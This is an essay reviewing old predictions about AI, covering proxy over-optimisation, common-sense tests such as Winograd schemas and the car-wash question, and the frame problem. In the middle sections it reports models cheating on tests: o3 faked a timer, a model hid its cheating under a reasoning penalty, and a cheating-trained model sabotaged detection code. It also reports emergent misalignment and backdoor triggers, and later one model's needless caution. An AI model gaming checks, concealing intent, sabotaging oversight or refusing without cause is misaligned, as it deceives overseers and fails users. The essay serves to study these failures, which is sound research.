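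Grace's defenders objected that nobody makes pictures by maximising a detector's score, because the results look horrible. Popular image generators combine a model of what pictures normally look like with a detector that steers them towards the request. A machine could plan its actions in the same way, by proposing plausible plans and favouring the ones that score well. This design is reasonable, but in such planning programs, giving the detector more weight produces plans that score higher and are less realistic. Giving it less weight keeps the plans close to what people have already done, and many people want AI to do things nobody has done yet, such as curing a disease.

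Both arguments are sound, and they concern different uses of a learned concept. Grace's is good evidence that a system learning a complicated category from data does not usually miss an essential part of it. It provides little evidence about what happens when a system searches hard for the case that scores highest.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

Researchers have measured how such a search affects language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. This score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

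In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to compare the proxy with human judgements, but these are expensive to collect. They used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. The language models came from the GPT-3 family, which is long obsolete, so the exact numbers are dated, but the general pattern has held up.

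The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-n: the model writes n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d = √K, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

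R = d(α − βd).

Here α is the rate at which the gold reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.25, and letting the proxy score rise by 1.2 for each unit of d, gives an invented but typical example:

| Answers per question (n) | Distance (d) | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
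| About 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

The true quality of the answers peaks at 147 tries, and by 24 million tries the selection has undone all of the gain, even though the proxy score improves steadily throughout.

For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to raise its score, the formula was R = d(α − β ln d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so people could optimise against them further before quality fell.

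Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise that varies as much as the gold reward does, and both follow a bell curve, the gold reward rises on average by half of any gain in the proxy. For it to fall, the relation between the two has to change as the answers become unusual. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the search then finds answers far longer than anyone wants. This is distribution shift caused by the search itself.

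Developers can limit the damage by stopping early or by collecting new judgements as the model changes. If they split the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k, provided α and β stay the same in every round.

Later studies extended the result. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of human feedback. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

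√min(ln M, K).

The reasoning is that M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Moving the model further than ln M allows adds no gain and risks over-optimising the proxy. More feedback therefore improves the model only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as Aouad and colleagues did, raises the limit by only about 40%, ignoring constants. In their tests, this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. It worked nearly as well when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

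Aouad and colleagues also describe a 2026 analysis by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy. In its mathematical model, a system that pursues an imperfect goal over a very large range of possible outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability. How closely real systems match this model is an open question. The experiments show only worse answers to ordinary questions.

All these experiments treat the gold reward as the truth, so they don't measure the gap between what people approve of and what they want. Gao and colleagues mentioned a simulated robot hand that was trained on human approval and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

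### Models that cheat on their tests

By 2025 models were doing this regularly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, though in under 1% of runs on another. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this, and it answered no every time.

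That answer is directly relevant to the 2008 dispute. The model could recognise what the user wanted but still did something else.

The same pattern appears when models can succeed only by cheating. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. On one version of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating in some of their experiments, so part of the problem was that the models had not treated the written instructions as more important than the tests.

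Punishing a model for admitting that it cheats can make the cheating harder to detect. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker (2025) trained a model with a penalty for any written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With a strong penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The penalty was another proxy, because it depended on what the model wrote about its conduct rather than the conduct itself.

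### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised dictators. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were of this kind, as were about 6% of its answers to a wider set. The original model gave almost no such answers.

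The researchers called this emergent misalignment. To find the cause, they kept the code the same but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect disappeared, so it apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant and had little to do with the code itself. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Without the phrase it behaved normally, so one network could behave both ways.

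Researchers at OpenAI led by Miles Wang later found a feature inside the network that strongly controlled the effect and was active in text by morally dubious characters. A few hundred examples of good conduct were enough to restore the model. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a network could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming bad in general, but only if they added a penalty for changing its other behaviour. Without the penalty, training produced the general change, which fitted the examples with a smaller adjustment to the weights.

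These results support the critics of the 2008 essay. Nobody had labelled insecure code, harmful advice and admiration for tyrants as one category, yet the network linked them. It had learned something like a general concept of bad conduct from text, and changing one part of that concept affected the rest. Yudkowsky himself welcomed the finding as possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to then, because it suggested that good qualities, including skill at writing secure code, were becoming tied together in the models.

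The insecure-code results also support Yudkowsky's argument. Thousands of examples of insecure code are consistent with both "write insecure code" and "be a bad assistant". The network's inductive bias, not the developers, determined which rule it learned, and it did so in a direction that few people expected. Yudkowsky's point that the choice between such rules depends on the learner and not on the data therefore holds for conduct as well as for pictures.

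In a November 2025 study, Anthropic linked this effect to cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly elsewhere. Asked to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The model's behaviour elsewhere evidently depended on whether the training made cheating look wrong, a distinction it could make only because it already had a concept of wrongdoing.

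### Which parts of the old claim survive

The claim that people could not convey a category like "good" before a machine became too powerful to correct has proved wrong, at least for the judgements that ordinary people agree on. The claim that a well-learned category can still be a bad thing to maximise has held up. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured are a small example, as is the image covered in eyes. Those curves are also evidence against treating every imperfect goal as fatal, since quality rose well before it fell and developers who stopped in time kept the gain. But they don't show how the balance would change for a system far more capable than its supervisors, because the worst outcome in these experiments was a poor answer.

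The distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it also holds up, and o3's ten answers to METR are stronger evidence for it than anything available in 2008. They show that a model can know what people want and still not do it, though most of the time models do roughly what people ask.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that although GPT-4's good conduct might be a pretence, it is simpler to suppose that the training worked and carried over to new situations, as it would in a person. Barnett accepts that this does not show that AI smarter than people will be easy to align, meaning to give the aims its developers intend. The argument's weakness is that a model that cares about people and a model that has only learned what earns approval would behave alike in most conversations. But if the claim that a model "doesn't really care" is compatible with every possible behaviour,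 no behaviour can test it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar complaint in its title.

Part of the claim can be tested by putting models in situations where what earns a high score differs from what the user wants. A model that cares only about the score should cheat whenever it expects to get away with it, while one that cares about the user should not. The tests with contradictory instructions did this, and the results varied with the model and the wording. Their weakness is that a model able to recognise a test can behave well just while it is being tested.

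## Everyday common sense

People leave much of what they mean unsaid. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash doesn't mention that the car has to be there, because they expect the listener to know that. Computer scientists call this shared background knowledge common sense, and around the year 2000 several of the best-known people in AI thought the field's main problem was that its programs lacked it.

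### Why Lenat wanted to enter it by hand

In their 2003 paper on computers and work, Autor, Levy and Murnane quoted Patrick Winston, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, who had written in 1999 that "reasoning programs still exhibit little or no common sense." Winston added that idioms and metaphors derailed language programs, and faces, trees and mountains derailed vision programs. He was describing the programs of the day, not making a claim about what AI could ever do.

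Marvin Minsky was harsher, saying in a 2003 speech at Boston University that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". He blamed researchers for building expert systems for one subject after another, each of which had to start from nothing because none accumulated everyday knowledge that the next could use. This is a "not by this method" claim. Minsky made an exception for Doug Lenat, who was trying to supply that knowledge.

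Lenat thought expert systems failed outside their own subject because they lacked everyday knowledge. He often said that a program for diagnosing skin diseases would conclude that a rusty car had measles. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down such knowledge in a formal language that a program could reason with. By 2003 his staff had entered more than a million rules.

Lenat had people enter common sense into Cyc by hand because encyclopaedias leave out what their readers already know, and those are the facts a program needs most. He reasoned that a program could not pick up common sense by reading, because it would need common sense to understand the text. He expected that once people had entered enough of it, Cyc would be able to learn from text by itself.

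The argument is weak because text can reflect a fact that nobody states outright. Hardly anyone writes that a large object won't go into a small container, but plenty of people write that the wardrobe wouldn't go through the door or that they had to buy a bigger suitcase. A program that learns to predict the next word will make fewer mistakes if it learns the pattern behind such sentences. Lenat's doubt was reasonable in 2003, when no program had learned much common sense from text.

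### A test made of pronouns

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a way to test for such knowledge. It uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after an example by Terry Winograd from 1972. In the best-known pair, the program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and has to say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. To get both right, a reader has to know how objects fit into containers.

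Simple tricks also fail on these pairs. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun gets only one sentence of each pair right, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. People score around 95%. The test's makers rejected sentences in which one word gave the answer away. For example, they ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "fast" and "racecar" often occur together. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the published collection, wrote about three schemas an hour.

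For several years the test looked very hard. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the only contest, held in 2016. Six programs entered a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, many of them taken from books, and the best scored 58%. Most entrants had built in the knowledge needed for the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018 a program scored 57.1% on the schemas themselves, the first result better than chance according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

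Language models then solved most of the test within a year. A researcher can test such a model on the trophy sentence by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and checking which version the model assigns a higher probability. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% with a model trained on ordinary text and then on similar pronoun problems. In November another group reached 90.1% after further training its model on a large set of schema-like problems written by crowd workers.

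### What the test's makers concluded

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had built the test with Levesque, concluded with their co-authors that solving Winograd schemas "is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning".

Other researchers had raised the same doubt before any program passed the test, so it was not just a reaction to the programs' success. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student would solve the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did much of the work.

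Some of the schemas were easier than their makers had intended. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so a program can find the answer from which words usually go together. Critics found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. These alone cannot explain the scores of 2019, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues also pointed to lenient scoring and to test material that had leaked into the training text. When they corrected for these problems, the scores of existing models fell significantly.

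The 90.1% score is therefore good evidence that a program can learn a lot about trophies and suitcases from text, but weak evidence that it will use such knowledge elsewhere. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked how far scores on later common-sense tests carry over to other tasks. They gave 23 models four standard tests, including WinoGrande, the crowd-written set used in 2019. They also gave the models eight tasks that need unstated knowledge, such as working out what a character in a story wrongly believes.

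If the tests measured common sense, models that did well on them should also have done well on the tasks. This held for the task about false beliefs and for one about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. For most of the others, the link was weak, inconsistent or negative. On average, about one of the top three models on a test was also among the top three on a task. The models ranked in nearly the same order on WinoGrande as on the false-belief task (a correlation of 0.88), but the match was much weaker when the WinoGrande questions were paraphrased (0.35).

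Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for each model's size, family and scores on unrelated subjects such as mathematics and grammar, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only 23 models, these controls could easily hide a real link, so the result doesn't show whether the tests measure anything beyond general ability. The models were also older open ones, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

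### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin, who wanted to wash his car, asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). His post spread, and commenters linked it to the frame problem, the old puzzle of how a machine can tell which unstated facts matter.

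Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the same question to each model, which had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive", the right answer. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never, and 106 of the 530 answers (20%) were right. Some of the right answers had absurd reasons. Perplexity's Sonar's reason was that walking burns calories and growing food takes energy, so driving 50 metres pollutes less.

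Wunderlich also had a polling firm ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". That is better than 46 of the 53 models did, but people who laughed at the chatbots had assumed that everyone would say it.

Wunderlich works for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and tools for giving them better context, and the article ends by recommending better context. Opper published all its runs, but a single question tested by a company with a stake in the result is weak evidence. Academic researchers have since tested the same failure more carefully.

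Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested seven models whose weights anyone can download, so they could measure how strongly each model favoured either answer. Six favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away, however the researchers phrased the question. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with those for a question about going for coffee, where walking makes sense over short distances.

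A person who understands the task would say "drive" to the car wash at every distance. The models' preferences instead changed with distance as they did for the coffee shop, with a roughly constant shift towards driving. On the researchers' scale, where positive numbers favour walking, GPT-OSS-120B scored +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. The car wash lowered this by about 2.5, to −1.6, so the model answered "drive". The other six favoured walking so strongly that a similar shift changed their answer only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. All seven treated the need for the car as one consideration among others.

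GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because it had only a weak bias toward walking, not because it reasoned better. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different wording and distance, it was right only once in ten tries.

### Having the knowledge

A model may recommend walking to a car wash even if it has learned that the car has to be there. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, then recommended walking anyway.

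Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* with 1,145 questions about plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each question included numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, spotted the flaw and refused to go along with the plan in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that had already made a strong model fail, and rewrote the ones that were too easy for it.

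They then retested four of the models, using only cases in which the model had noticed the problem the first time but complied anyway. When they pointed out the catch, or asked about the relevant fact without the story around it, each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of these cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the framing of the question suppresses it. But the retest is poor evidence about the cases in which a model noticed nothing, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

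Evidence from inside the networks partly fills this gap. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of two open models to tell whether a question contained an unstated condition like the one in the car-wash question. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They also copied part of a model's internal state from a question that stated the condition into a run on one that did not. This pushed Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B, where the information seems to be present but not to influence the choice. The classifier might have picked up differences in wording between the two kinds of question, so its accuracy does not prove that the models grasp the condition.

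Even so, Lenat was wrong that people would have to enter common sense by hand before a machine could learn from text. None of these models started from a hand-built store of everyday facts, yet they can state far more of them than the 2016 contestants' programs could. Minsky's complaint that every program started from nothing was true when he made it but no longer holds, since one model now answers questions about cooking, tax and plumbing with the same weights.

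### Using it without a reminder

Asking only questions like the car-wash one can overstate a model's common sense, because a model that answers "drive" whenever a car is involved will get them all right, even if it ignores whether the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote questions in pairs. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, can walk, so a model that accounts for whether the car is needed should change its answer.

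Their main test, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs, and the two versions differ by a word or a few. In one pair "couch" becomes "lamp", because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp is not. Five people judged each version of a question, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four of the five agreed. Ten models then answered every question seven times. Results for four of them, with the human raters for comparison, were as follows:

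| | Acted on the condition when it applied | Acted on it when it did not | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

A model that ignored the condition would have a difference of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect in the left-hand column but came fourth of the ten overall, because it was often cautious without reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to match the human raters, whose score is somewhat too high because their own judgements decided which questions stayed in the test.

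The remaining weakness is with the unstated condition that an object has to be at the destination. The ten models acted on it 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of condition. For example, when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

Adding general advice, such as an instruction to think step by step or to list what must be true first, rarely helped. Only one of the twelve comparisons the researchers had planned in advance showed a reliable gain, of four points. Wu and colleagues reported much larger gains from similar advice, but every question in their test contains a trap, so a model that began treating every question as a trick would have improved too.

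Winston's remark that reasoning programs have "little or no common sense" was true in 1999 but no longer is, since a model can now take account of unstated conditions 92% of the time. The narrower claim that machines miss such conditions more often than careful people do still holds for most of the models tested, at least when the condition is that something has to be present.

These tests cover models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they do not show how GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 would perform. Like the altered logos, the original question is no longer a fair test. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Marina Danilevsky says that models have learned the example from the web. Her colleague Chris Hay says the failures come mostly from small models and models with their "thinking" mode switched off.

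The nearest evidence on newer models comes from robots. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in October on tasks in which a robot has to search for and inspect things before it acts. The models failed most of the tasks, although they could carry out the individual movements reliably when the researchers supplied the hidden information. Between 66% and 74% of their failures began with missing evidence or a wrong decision, and the rest with a botched movement or an accident. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes used up their allowed decisions without opening the right hiding place. Deciding where to look takes planning and memory as well as common sense, so the result is only loosely comparable with the written tests.

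### Using it every time

Of the 11 models that passed Wunderlich's test on a single try, six failed at least once when asked ten times. Sonar failed all ten, giving the same essay about food production as before but reaching the opposite conclusion. Even ten right answers out of ten are limited evidence, because a model that fails a quarter of the time would still get all ten right in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

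*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested four Claude and four GPT models on 100 questions, in 20 groups, that were meant to be trivial for people. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a dock to get a boat repaired. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right 80.3% of the time, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 39.7% of the time.

Tang also counted the questions that a model got right on every run, which came to 74 for the best model. The paper mentions ten runs per question, but its totals are out of 300, which implies three. If the best model's mistakes had been random, it would have got only about 52 of the 100 questions right all three times (0.803³). Its mistakes were instead concentrated in the other 26 questions, where it was right in just 19 of 78 attempts. This looks more like consistent trouble with particular questions than occasional random error.

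Some of the apparent blind spots may be flaws in the test. Tang didn't try the questions on people, and there were three that no model ever got right. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or phone the provider. The answer key accepts only phoning, although anyone with a mobile phone could do either.

Other failures are hard to blame on the question. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested models on a one-sentence puzzle: Alice has some number of brothers and sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one set of small numbers and almost never with another, over 60 attempts each. It had no such trouble when asked how many siblings Alice has or how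 many girls there are, so it could do the arithmetic and understood the family relationships. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 did better on average, but their accuracy still varied widely. All of these models are now old.

Changing the surrounding text can have the same effect as changing the numbers. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 tries when given a short set of instructions for reasoning in steps. With the same instructions inside the longer prompts of a working product, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 tries with one prompt and none of 20 with another.

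Lenat's complaint that programs are brittle, doing well inside their territory and absurdly just outside it, therefore still holds in a milder form. In 2023, shortly before his death, he and Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Winograd history, argued that language models should be combined with a system like Cyc, whose conclusions people can trace step by step. Lenat had earlier presented Cyc as a way for machines to get everyday knowledge, but he was now recommending it as a check on machines that had got that knowledge from text.

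It is harder to say how much worse the machines are than people on this point. Each of the 10,000 people in Wunderlich's poll answered only once, so the 71.5% could mean that about seven in ten people always notice the catch, or that most people notice it about seven times in ten.

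## Knowing what is relevant, having a body, and understanding

A chatbot that tells someone to walk to the car wash can usually also say, if asked, that the car has to be there, but it fails to use that fact when giving the advice. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that the standard kind of computation cannot, in general, use relevant facts at the right moment. Hubert Dreyfus, also a philosopher, argued in 2007 that doing so takes a body with needs like a person's. The philosopher John Searle made a different argument, which would apply even to a machine that never gave a wrong answer.

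### A cup, a cupboard and a spoon

Fodor and Dreyfus both started from the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot stores its knowledge as sentences in logic, including that a cup is white and in the cupboard. Its programmers have written one rule for painting, which changes an object's colour, and one for moving, which changes an object's position. The robot moves the cup to the table. It can deduce that the cup is on the table, but not that the cup is still white, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

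The programmers can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but then they need similar rules for weight, temperature, ownership and so on. With M actions and N properties, they need nearly M × N such rules, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000.

It would be better to have one general rule that everything stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic cannot express this rule, because new facts never cancel old conclusions in it. But someone who learns that the robot dropped the cup into a pot of paint has to withdraw the conclusion that the cup is still white. Researchers eventually built logics that allow this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

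Philosophers used the name for a wider problem. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it has moved too, although nobody mentioned it. A robot that knew as much as a person would take far too long to check every fact after every movement. Many symbolic programs therefore update only the facts that an action directly concerns, so they lose track of the spoon.

Programmers also cannot list the relevant facts in advance, because relevance depends on the purpose. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, called the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original puzzle, and solving that puzzle in logic indeed did not answer them.

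### Fodor's argument

Fodor had done more than almost anyone to promote the theory that thinking is computation. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he argued that the theory covers only part of the mind. By computation he meant the classical kind, which works through sentence-like representations according to their form. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often decide what to believe by inference to the best explanation, choosing the belief that makes most sense of everything else they believe.
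2. How good an explanation is depends on the whole set of beliefs, for example on how much it simplifies or complicates them.
3. Classical computation responds only to local features of a representation, meaning its parts and their arrangement.
4. A belief's effect on the whole set is not a local feature. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow upsets a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, although the thought has the same parts in both cases.
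5. So classical computation cannot perform inference to the best explanation.

Collins (2001), reviewing the book, illustrates the third step with a vending machine. The machine reacts to a fifty-pence coin's size, shape and density, but it cannot react to the coin's value, because that also depends on the state and its laws.

Fodor's claim was about minds, and he remarked that AI was supposed to be engineering. But if his argument were sound, it would also limit classical programs. He wrote that somebody might fix the problem eventually, but he did not expect it soon, and "not with the tools that we currently have in hand". In the terms used for the other claims, this is partly "not by this method" and partly "not without a major advance". He was less careful about the main alternative, connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks. Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*,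 quotes him as calling it "simply hopeless".

The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. In *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, Ludwig and Schneider (2008) use one of Fodor's own examples against him. The sentence "John loves Mary" always adds three words to a text, but whether the new total is odd or even depends on the rest of the text. Fodor denied that thoughts work like this, because the same thought complicates some plans more than others. Ludwig and Schneider answer that this difference is also in the result, while the thought's contribution stays the same. Similarly, a gram of matter has the same mass wherever it lands, but it would have no noticeable effect on the Moon and could make a star on the brink of collapse give way.

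Their objection defeats the proof of impossibility but leaves a practical problem. Any belief may be relevant to any other. For example, a cold day may remind somebody of Beethoven's Ninth because they first heard it in freezing weather. A machine that checked every belief in turn would be too slow. Ludwig and Schneider regard this as an empirical puzzle that nobody had shown to be unsolvable.

Other critics doubted that people have the abilities described in the first two steps. Robert Wilson (2004) points out in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* that a rule of good reasoning isn't evidence that anyone follows it. Pinker notes that many of Fodor's examples come from the history of science, where thousands of people worked for centuries and corrected one another. A single investor, by contrast, relies on a brother-in-law's tip and on what everyone else seems to be buying. If people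 only approximate the best explanation, a machine doesn't need to do better.

### Whether attention refutes Fodor

The transformer, the type of network behind large language models, appeared in 2017. It represents each word (strictly, each piece of a word) as a list of numbers, and at every layer it updates that list using the other words in the text. This step is called attention. From each word the network computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to get a score s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

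weight of word j = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ).

It then adds up the values in those proportions. Suppose a text contains three facts, each simplified to one item: there will be no wind tomorrow, petrol is cheap, and it is Tuesday. If the next sentence is about a sailing trip, its query might score 3 against the wind and 0 against the others, which gives weights of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. If the trip is by car, the query might score 3 against petrol and 0 against the others, and the weight on the wind drops to 4.5%. The key for the wind is the same in both cases. Each multiplication uses only its own inputs, but the result depends on everything in the text, as Ludwig and Schneider said it could.

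Fodor had considered a computer that takes in all its beliefs at once but, by Pinker's account, thought this would require processing an implausibly large database. A transformer does something similar with its context, the text it is currently working on. Each word attends to all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 words needs about 500,000 comparisons and a text of a million words about 500 billion, repeated many times in every layer. This was infeasible in 2000, but faster chips have since made it practical.

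This still doesn't quite refute Fodor. His argument concerned systems whose symbols keep the same form wherever they occur, whereas a transformer's numbers for "wind" change from layer to layer according to the words around it. A critic could answer that the chip running the transformer takes only simple local steps, like any classical computer, so classical computation is enough after all. Pinker made a similar reply in 2005, before transformers existed, pointing out that software can give a computer abilities that its elementary steps don't suggest. But Fodor was attacking the idea that the mind's own architecture resembles Turing's machine, and his argument doesn't cover a neural network that merely runs on such a machine.

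Fodor's dismissal of neural networks has been overturned. It rested on an argument he published with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988 that a system's structure must guarantee certain abilities. For example, anyone who can think "John loves Mary" must also be able to think "Mary loves John". They thought a network might have one ability without the other. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of this dispute, describes the success of deep networks as directly conflicting with the spirit of that view, because engineers did not build the structure in.

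Part of the worry remains, however. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. A model has no such difficulty when the fact is in its context. Attention connects everything in the text at hand, but the facts a network learned in training are not all connected this way. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the asymmetry may well have shrunk in newer ones.

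Tests aimed directly at the frame problem are weaker evidence than the car-wash questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) gave 13 models one written task on each problem, with five tries each, and several commercial models consistently scored well. But philosophers have published discussions of both problems for decades, so a model could score well because those discussions were in its training data. The car-wash questions require a model to notice the relevant fact without being told that relevance is the subject.

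Fodor's forecast was true when he made it but no longer holds, because machines now weigh a large body of information at once, using a tool that nobody had in 2000. Whether people do this in a similar way is a question for psychology and can't be settled by how well machines perform.

### Dreyfus on frames and bodies

Dreyfus had been criticising AI since 1965 and drew on philosophers such as Martin Heidegger. Heidegger held that people mostly deal with things by using them and only sometimes by considering facts about them. For example, someone leaving a room goes through the door without first noting that it is a door.

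In the 1960s and 1970s Dreyfus's opponent was Marvin Minsky, who proposed giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party that listed the facts normally relevant there. Dreyfus replied that a program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require another frame, and choosing that frame would require another, without end. He saw this regress as a sign that the whole approach was mistaken and that storing more facts would not help.

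Dreyfus's record on Symbolic AI is good. As he predicted, programs that worked in small artificial worlds did not grow into programs with general knowledge. The pioneers' forecasts he attacked were badly wrong about timing. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's judgement that time has proven "the accuracy and perceptiveness" of some of Dreyfus's comments. It also quotes Dreyfus as saying in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up."

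Dreyfus made mistakes too. In The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, complains that Dreyfus said some programs were impossible when a beginner could write them. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program called Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost.

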